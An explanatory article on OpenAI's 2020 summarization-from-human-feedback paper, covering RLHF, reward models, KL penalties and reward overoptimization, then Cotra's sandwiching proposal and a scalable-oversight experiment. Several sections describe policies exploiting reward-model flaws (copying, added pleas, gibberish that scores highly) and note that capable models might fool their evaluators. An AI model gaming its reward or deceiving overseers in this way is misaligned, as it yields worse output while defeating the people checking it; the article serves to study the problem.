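# OpenAI's 2020 Paper on Summarization from Human Feedback and What It Taught About Reward Overoptimization

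## Training a summarizer on human judgments, 2017 to 2020

In September 2020, nine researchers at the AI company OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts, trained one model to predict which summary a person would pick, and trained a second model to write summaries that score well on that prediction. In most comparisons, people preferred the second model's summaries to ones written by humans. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The paper also includes an early measurement of overoptimization, which occurs when further training toward the predicted score starts to make the summaries worse.

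A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on a large body of text makes it fluent. In 2020 the usual next step was to fine-tune it on human-written examples. For summarization, this meant training a supervised model on posts or articles paired with reference summaries, so that each reference summary became more probable. Stiennon and colleagues argued that learning to imitate these summaries was not the same as learning to write good ones. The training objective penalizes an invented fact no more than a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to reproduce bad human summaries along with good ones. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric, counts the word overlap between a summary and the reference. When the team compared pairs of summaries from their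 best models, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of examples. A policy (here, the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs) produces an output and receives a reward. Training then makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. But no formula measures how good a summary is, and a person can't grade the million or so outputs that one training run uses.

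### Backflips and copied sentences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced most human feedback with predictions from a learned model. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, where people can often recognize good behavior that they couldn't demonstrate. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land on its foot.

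The researchers asked people to compare clips because their comparisons were more consistent than their numerical scores. They then turned the comparisons into rewards using the same idea as Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two clips' rewards predicts how often a person prefers one to the other, just as the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

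In a side experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The team concluded that people have to keep making comparisons while the policy changes.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed that advice when they applied the method to text. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and collected new human labels throughout training. This worked well for simple matters of style, where 5,000 judgments were enough to make the model continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. Summarization took 60,000 judgments, each a choice among four candidates, and it went wrong.

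Paid labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the researchers found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, skipping greetings and other preamble. They called their models "smart copiers". An even simpler procedure, copying the first three sentences, did slightly better with the labelers.

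The instructions partly explain why labelers favored copying. The researchers told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from the supervised model, which paraphrased and often swapped names. But this can't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copies to the human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it is a fast way to make sure that nothing is false. Two authors choosing among the same four summaries agreed about 60% of the time, while an author and a labeler agreed well under half the time, where chance gives 25%. The policy had learned to produce what the labelers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

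Because labeling was continuous, the reward model had already trained on a careless labeler's answers by the time anyone identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches next time and to freeze the reward model while the policy trained, although the 2017 experiments had given reason not to freeze reward models.

### The 2020 pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues started with a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary in a line or two. They removed duplicates, follow-up posts, some sensitive topics and forums that outsiders would struggle to understand. They also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length on comparisons. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They chose not to train on the more popular CNN/Daily Mail news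 collection because copying an article's opening sentences already does very well there.

The team's models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and followed the design of GPT-3. The team fine-tuned them on the Reddit summaries to produce a supervised model at each size. It then repeated three steps several times. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, the team trained a reward model on all comparisons so far, and it trained a policy against that reward model. The pairs came from the supervised models, earlier trained policies and the reference summaries. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in total.

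The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that gives a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Write x for a post, y for a summary and r(x, y) for that number. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that one can read it as a probability. If the two summaries get equal scores, the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Only differences matter, which leaves the zero point free, and the team set it so that reference summaries score 0 on average.

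Next the policy, starting from the supervised model, writes summaries of posts and receives for each one the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to summary y for post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model assigns to the same summary. The logarithm of their ratio is large when the policy is much more likely than the supervised model to produce the summary. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The whole subtracted term is the KL penalty, and the weight β sets its strength.

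Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring varied outputs instead of collapsing onto a single kind of summary. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because nobody has checked the reward model's scores on other kinds of text.

The KL penalty constrained the policy only loosely. In the main runs β was 0.05, and the 6.7B policy ended 14 nats from the supervised model. A typical summary from the policy was therefore about a million times more probable than it had been under the supervised model (e^14 is roughly 1.2 million). The penalty for this was only 0.7 points of reward, a gap that corresponds to two-to-one odds of being preferred in a single comparison.

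Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that maximizes the reward. It samples a batch of summaries, compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the value network, and makes the summaries that scored higher than predicted more probable. It also limits how much one update can change the model. The reward comes only when the summary is complete, so PPO has to infer which tokens contributed to it. Each main run sampled a million summaries, and the 6.7B run took about 320 GPU-days.

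### Repairing the labels

The training method was similar to that of 2019, which also had a KL penalty. The team made a larger change in how it worked with labelers. It used about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They were paid by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one incentive to take shortcuts. Each went through paid training on shared examples, and for some comparisons they saw the researchers' choice and reasons right after answering. Only people who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement stayed on. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team let the weakest performers go. The researchers had time for this checking because they collected judgments in large offline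 batches.

They also changed the task so that labelers read each summary by itself and wrote down what they took it to mean before seeing the post. This exposed gaps that a reader who already knew the story would fill in without noticing. It also fit the team's definition of quality, which was how well a summary informs someone who will never read the post.

On a test set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers about as often (77%, ±2 points) as researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points). Agreement was not higher because the task is hard, and two decent summaries of the same post often differ only in what they leave out. Across the whole training set, labelers' estimated agreement with researchers was 73%. A majority vote of three labelers did better than a single labeler, but the team mostly collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

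### Results on Reddit and on the news

Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7B feedback model was about 70%.

Length accounts for some of this, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies drifted toward the maximum length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeler's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. The 6.7B figure fell to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at that size. In separate ratings on a seven-point scale, the feedback model's clearest advantage was coverage, or how much of the important information the summary included.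 Its summaries earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

These figures don't show that the model is better than a competent human summarizer, because Reddit users wrote the reference summaries at the end of their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledged that people can write better ones.

The team then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, with no further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

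| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, because both models had trained only on Reddit summaries. The feedback model transferred to news far better. It nearly matched the model trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long. The reward model also transferred, agreeing with labelers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

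The top row suggests that coming close to the reference summaries is a weaker achievement than it sounds. The researchers suspected an error when labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, so they checked 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had favored the opening sentences by 3 points or more. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point, often because the news site wrote its "highlights" for people who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The labelers were right, and a widely used benchmark contained poor reference summaries. OpenAI also reported that its model's news summaries beat the references after a correction for length, but this result depends heavily on the correction because the two sets overlap so little in length.

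### What the comparison leaves open

An early critic of the paper pointed out that the people who judged the final summaries were apparently the same people whose comparisons had trained the reward model. A group should be expected to like the output of a model trained on its own preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" the year before, and their own 96% result shows why. The 2020 team had a partial answer, which was that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time on the evaluations behind the headline figures. That makes a repeat of the 2019 failure, in which labelers rewarded something the researchers didn't care about, unlikely. But the researchers had trained the labelers and selected them for agreement, so the 61% result shows that the model learned this team's idea of a good summary. The paper offers little evidence of how well other people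 would like the results.

The critic also doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. The project combines learning a score from human comparisons with using reinforcement learning to train a policy toward a score, but neither idea depends on the other. The first could succeed even if the second is an inefficient way to improve summaries. If a summary gets one name wrong, a labeler could mark that name, and ordinary training could make it less probable. An algorithm would then not have to infer the location of the mistake from a single score at the end of the summary.

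In the paper's appendix, Stiennon and colleagues report similar evidence from best-of-N, which means drawing N summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score, with no further training. At equal average reward, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward. PPO's advantage is that it needs extra computation only once, in training, whereas best-of-N has to generate N summaries for every request. That is a practical reason to use reinforcement learning, but it doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning finds better summaries.

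Stiennon and colleagues pointed out a bigger gap themselves. Their comparisons took thousands of hours of careful, well-supervised labor, while the supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had happened to write. A fair test would have used the same amount of labor to write excellent summaries and then fine-tuned a supervised model on them, but they did not run it because it was too expensive. So the 61% and the 43% differ in both the method and the quality of the human effort behind them, and the paper does not separate the effects of the two.

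The paper also does not isolate what stopped the copying seen in 2019. The labels were better, the models were up to nine times larger, and the policy now started from a supervised model. In the NeurIPS reviews of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the authors had tested their claim that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them continuously. The published paper includes no such experiment. It also does not establish why a frozen reward model worked here after failing in Pong. Plausible reasons include the KL penalty, which was absent in 2017, and the repeated rounds of labeling summaries from newer policies. The reviewers found almost nothing new in the technique and recommended the paper largely for its execution, results and data.

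Later work is relevant to both doubts but doesn't quite resolve them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had people criticize a model's summaries, used the criticisms to improve the summaries, and fine-tuned on the results with supervised learning. With only 100 pieces of written feedback, the fine-tuned model's summaries roughly matched human ones, with a win rate of 51% (give or take 5 points) against them. Fine-tuning on the unimproved summaries gave 44%. Better examples evidently help a good deal, but these percentages can't be compared with those from 2020 because the evaluators and models were different.

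*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps the human comparisons but removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] in place of r(x, y), so a single round of ordinary training makes preferred summaries more probable relative to rejected ones. In summarization it matched or improved on PPO. This fairly strongly supports the critic's second doubt, since most of the benefit seems to come from the comparisons, and PPO was one of several ways to get it. Neither project tested spending the same budget on demonstrations.

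### The 2024 reproduction

For more than three years, outsiders had trouble reproducing OpenAI's results, partly because small programming choices can decide whether this kind of training works. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarization pipeline from scratch with OpenAI's published comparisons and the openly available Pythia models, and documented more than 20 such choices. For example, the reward model's score is meaningful only at the marker that ends a summary, so a summary without that marker has to receive a fixed score of −1, or the policy trains on noise.

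In 2020, OpenAI trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each with different random seeds. Larger models produced more accurate reward models and better final summaries. The best 6.9B policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. Policies trained with PPO also beat supervised models at every summary length, so length alone did not explain their advantage.

GPT-3.5, another OpenAI language model, judged these comparisons, so the 80% isn't directly comparable to the 70% from human labelers. Like the labelers, it may also favor long summaries, since it preferred the PPO summaries more as they got longer. But GPT-3.5 had not produced the training comparisons, so the result is some evidence that the 2020 models' summaries didn't appeal only to the people who had trained them. Huang and colleagues did not collect new demonstrations, so their supervised models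 still learned from Reddit users.

Two of the four smallest policies failed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85 nats, compared with 14 to 18 for OpenAI's final policies. Even after the KL penalty, they earned higher total reward than the runs that didn't fail. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, and the researchers found whole sentences in the output with no spaces between the words.

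## Optimizing the reward model too far, and the authors' conclusions in 2020

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately caused the kind of failure that Huang and colleagues later ran into by accident, when two of their policies collapsed. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how hard they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the scores became useless. They expected a limit because the reward model had limited capacity and had learned from a small number of comparisons covering a fairly narrow range of summaries.

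### Weakening the KL penalty

The experiment used rm3, an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and about three quarters as much training data as the final ones. The team trained policies against it with different values of β. Small reductions in β let a policy move much further from the supervised model. Policies trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away from it. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results alongside the win rates that the reward model predicted.

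Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization against the reward model. With further optimization, their actual preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually policies with higher predicted scores produced summaries that labelers liked less. OpenAI reported that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Past that level, the reward model was scoring text with almost no human-written equivalent.

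The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from a policy 250 nats from the supervised model. In one of the posts, a 28-year-old snowboarder in San Jose says he has always wanted to do gymnastics and asks whether he is too old to start. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight summaries contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the same insult and the word "pls", even though the posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge and a girlfriend's ex. Stiennon and colleagues remarked that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. That description fits the gymnastics summary only loosely, since the man isn't postponing anything and the summary omits his question about age.

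At a distance of 250 nats, probabilities change by a factor of about 10^108, compared with a million at 14 nats. In practice, the supervised model would never have written any of these summaries.

The appendix also lists which comparisons went into each reward model, and this largely explains the collapse. The team had about 47,000 comparisons when it trained rm3. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy was just 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The most heavily optimized summaries in the data came from a best-of-63 procedure, at 3.2 nats. The reward model therefore had no training data from 20 nats away, let alone 250.

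The team then collected labels for policies that had moved further from their starting point. Of the roughly 17,700 comparisons it added for the final reward models, about two thirds included summaries from the three policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, therefore stayed within the distances that labelers had covered. This probably explains much of why the frozen reward model remained reliable. Staying within that range doesn't guarantee reliability, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, and two policies 18 nats from the same starting point can write quite different summaries.

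### Three summaries

A small calculation shows how quality can rise first and fall later while the score only rises. For any post x, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence has the form

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

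*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs, with the supervised model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A smaller β gives the reward model's scores more weight. At β = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a summary's relative odds by e, about 2.7, which is also the reward model's estimate of the odds that a labeler would prefer it. At β = 0.05, the value in the 2020 paper's main runs, the same advantage multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. A real PPO run moves toward this optimum but doesn't reach it.

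Now suppose that only three summaries of a post are possible. Summary A is good, with a true value of 1, and the reward model correctly gives it a score of 1. Summary B is mediocre, with a true value and a score of 0. Summary C is gibberish with a true value of −1, but the reward model gives it a 2. The supervised model writes A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time. The optimal policies look like this:

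| β | A | B | C | Expected score | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 30.8% | 0.6% | 68.6% | 1.68 | −0.38 | 2.26 |

At β = 1, most of the probability that moves goes from B to A, and the reward model is right about those two. Its error on C does little harm because C is still rare. But as β falls, the exponential shifts probability toward the summary with the highest score, however rare it was at first. By β = 0.25, the policy writes gibberish more than two thirds of the time, and the expected score is the highest in the table.

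The example also shows why a reward model can look fine in testing. This one correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different summaries drawn from the supervised model, but fewer than 1% of those drawn from the policy at β = 0.25. Its accuracy drops only because the mix of summaries has changed.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a more general version that splits the reward into a part that tracks true quality and a spurious part that people's comparisons also rewarded. Dividing by a small β magnifies both, and the spurious part can become the main influence on the policy's outputs. The harm is greatest when the spurious feature correlated with quality in the training comparisons but no longer does in use. Gans suggests a stronger KL penalty as a precaution, although it reduces the improvement when the reward model is right.

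### Best-of-N and ROUGE

Best-of-N applies a milder dose of optimization, and one can calculate the dose in advance. Rank all the summaries that the supervised model might write by their scores, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N draws then lands at position u with probability density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the summaries that best-of-N picks, which is log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] equals −1/N, the result is

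KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula gives 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound rather than an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most make the model always produce the better one, a divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the N draws. That is a reasonable assumption for summaries of a few dozen tokens, so the 2020 figures should be close.

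Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, best-of-N can't move very far from the starting policy. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimated that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in settings such as summarization before true quality began to fall. By the formula, best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples per post to move that far, and more than 3 million to match the 14 nats of the final 6.7B policy. Given the 10-nat estimate, the final 2020 policies, at 14 and 18 nats, may have been at or slightly past their best point. It is hard to tell, because the 2020 paper's only PPO curve is for rm3, and the final reward models had better data.

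Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to compare metrics. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B supervised model, picked the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models, and had labelers judge the winners. Best-of-N suits this comparison because it depends only on how each metric ranks the summaries. PPO also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would have the same effect as halving β, and there is no obvious way to convert points of ROUGE into points of reward.

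Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and preference peaked at a substantially lower level. Overoptimization therefore affects ROUGE as well as learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had seen it with ROUGE, and others had seen it with learned rewards in robotics. ROUGE is also limited by the reference summary, because a summary with a perfect score would reproduce the reference and could only tie with it. A reward model doesn't have this limit because it can score a summary higher than the reference.

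PPO had to move further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward and similar quality. In theory, the optimal policy π* gets the most reward possible for its KL divergence, so no other method can reach the same reward with less. Because best-of-N needed less than PPO, PPO must have fallen short of the optimum, and some of its divergence added no reward. That extra divergence apparently did little harm to the summaries, but it means that the same number of nats doesn't indicate the same amount of overoptimization under both methods.

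### Flaws the reward model already had

The final reward models did well on most of the team's tests. In one test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The 6.7B reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, an error that ROUGE is poor at catching, the same model preferred the original 97.2% of the time.

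The 6.7B reward model was biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that when an improvement made a summary shorter, people still preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The policies' drift toward the maximum length therefore came partly from this bias, in addition to the labelers' real preference for longer summaries.

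The researchers also took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. People on that forum aren't asking for advice, so the question makes the summary worse, but the 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. This is probably because most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where a good summary often ends with a request for advice. The overoptimized summaries, which came from a policy trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, all end with some kind of plea. The same flaw may be the cause, although the paper doesn't test the connection.

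The 6.7B reward model mostly avoided this mistake, favoring the added question only about a quarter of the time. But when given a choice between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it picked the repetition 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the 1.3B model. Greater size improved overall accuracy but still left errors that a policy could exploit, including some that the smaller model made less often.

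The reward model did worse on summaries from a policy trained against it, as one might expect from the three-summary example. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, but 62.3% of the time on pairs from the 6.7B feedback model. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell from about 57% on the supervised model's summaries to chance on the feedback model's.

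Most of this drop probably comes from harder comparisons. Two summaries from a well-trained policy tend to resemble each other, which makes it hard to choose between them. Labelers agreed with each other 60.4% of the time (plus or minus about 6 points) on the feedback model's summaries, compared with 70.8% on the supervised model's. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which came from a single reinforcement-learning policy. The reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. But the margin of error on the 60.4% figure is wide, so the data can't rule out some early overoptimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

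### What the authors concluded

The first limitation that Stiennon and colleagues discussed was the amount of compute and labor their method required. The 6.7B policy took 320 GPU-days to train, and labeling took thousands of hours. Their measurements suggest that improving the reward model would also take substantial resources. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. At that rate, raising accuracy by 5% through labels alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

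OpenAI argued that the method was nevertheless cost-effective for training a high-quality model on a specific task, since a small model trained with human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it. The authors also expected reward modeling to scale better than demonstrations to tasks where writing a good example takes rare skill or a lot of time. Summarizing a Reddit post is not such a task, so their results did not show this.

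The second limitation is that training on human feedback moves a model toward a notion of good behavior that somebody has already chosen. OpenAI wrote that it is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be." The researchers decided for themselves what made a summary good, which they thought was acceptable for a task with a fairly clear goal. For tasks where people disagree about the right behavior, they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. They recommended that the groups a model affects help define good behavior and work as labelers.

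The project itself was far from following this recommendation. Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree. Their backgrounds hardly matter for judging whether a summary covers a post about fleas, but could matter a lot for judging how a model should answer a political or medical question. The recommendation also leaves open what to do when the affected groups disagree with each other. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons gives each output one score, so it can represent a real conflict of values only as noise.

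The authors also warned about misuse. Someone could use the same method to train a model to manipulate people's beliefs or make them dependent on it, because the method works for any behavior that labelers can be paid to reward. The authors said there were few obvious solutions.

For future work, Stiennon and colleagues were most interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output, such as answering questions when checking the answers would take a lot of research. Overoptimization is more worrying in these tasks because it is harder to detect. The team discovered the decline in summary quality because labelers could read a post and its summary and see that the summary was bad. If the labelers had been unable to tell, the actual preference curve might have kept rising along with the predicted one, and the researchers would have had no warning. They expected more capable systems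 to make subtler and more serious mistakes, which would make this situation more common.

The OpenAI researchers suggested giving people tools that help them evaluate outputs quickly and accurately, including AI systems that would themselves learn from human feedback. The 2020 project didn't test this idea. These AI systems would also learn from an imperfect reward model, so their developers would have to watch for overoptimization in them too. Even measuring the problem on summaries had required new human labels for each policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) later avoided collecting new human labels by using a fixed reward model in place of human labelers.

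## Cotra's research proposal and InstructGPT, 2021 and 2022

In March 2021, six months after the summarization paper appeared, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy used it as a partial example of a new kind of alignment research. Aligning a model here means getting it to use its existing abilities for what people want. Cotra's essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), starts with GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. GPT-3 had trained on a lot of text about illness, and some ways of prompting it suggested that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it didn't do this reliably, because its training had only made it good at continuing text, and a plausible continuation of a question about a rash is whatever some internet user might have replied.

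Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. The bar is low, since GPT-3 only had to be capable of giving better medical advice than Reddit users, not doctors. But because those users know less about medicine than the model does, they would find it hard to train it to give its best advice, or to tell whether they had succeeded. Cotra expected people to face the same problem later with systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and thought researchers should practice on narrower cases first. If serious failures were coming, it would also be better to encounter them first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

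The practice only helps if the task is hard to score. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but a computer can check who won, and that result is enough to train it. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can write a scoring rule. Training a bigger model wouldn't count, since that adds ability instead of drawing out ability the model already has.

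### Cotra's reading of the 2020 paper

Cotra suggested that a project should have three parts:

- **Reward learning:** find a training procedure that lets a group of people train a model to do a task better than they could do it, and ideally better than they could recognize without help.
- **Scalability:** show that the human work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.
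- **Robustness:** study the trained model's behavior and remove problems such as lying. Cotra grouped this with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. Stiennon and colleagues had achieved "the easier version" of reward learning and a small part of the rest. Their model surpassed the human demonstrations, which were summaries written by Reddit users. It didn't surpass what the labelers could evaluate, because anyone can read a post and decide which of two summaries is better in a few minutes. Cotra credited the team with getting better judgments from its labelers through training, quality control and clearer questions. The team made no explicit argument about scalability, although nothing in the method is specific to summaries. For robustness, Cotra pointed to the overoptimized summaries and the KL penalty that guards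 against them.

The 2020 experiment tested whether human comparisons could help a model do better than mediocre examples, under conditions where the comparisons were mostly sound. When a commenter asked whether this kind of research was already standard, Cotra replied that nobody had published any under the stricter definition, in which the model can outperform its trainers' evaluations.

### Sandwiching

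If the supervisors can't judge a model's work, someone else has to check whether their supervision worked. Cotra's solution was to "sandwich" the model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable.

One of Cotra's examples uses a model that writes short computer programs. Researchers first fine-tune it with demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, which sets a standard. They then try to match that standard using only people who can't code. These people can have help, such as models that explain technical terms or a procedure that splits the problem into pieces they understand. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth insisted that no data from the experts should be used in this second round of training. Cotra agreed and regretted not emphasizing it.

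Cotra saw no particular reason why the same aids, if they worked on many tasks and for people at many levels of skill, would fail once a model became slightly better than the best humans. This is the weakest step in the argument, because no sandwiching experiment can test it directly. Commenting on a draft, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related limit: experts can check whether a method has fooled the novices only while the model is too weak to fool the experts too, and only if the researchers don't keep trying methods until one passes.

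The AI company Anthropic ran the first published test. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an unreliable 52-billion-parameter assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice exams, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

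| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points or more higher than either did alone. Participants reported several useful tricks, such as asking about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the chat between questions, to catch contradictions in the model's answers.

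The experiment was much easier than the one Cotra had described. Nobody trained a model, and existing answer keys replaced experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

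Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People's conversations with the model averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they didn't talk to it at all. Perhaps they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will stop working as models improve. The turn counts are weak evidence, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, where participants couldn't have known the answers in advance.

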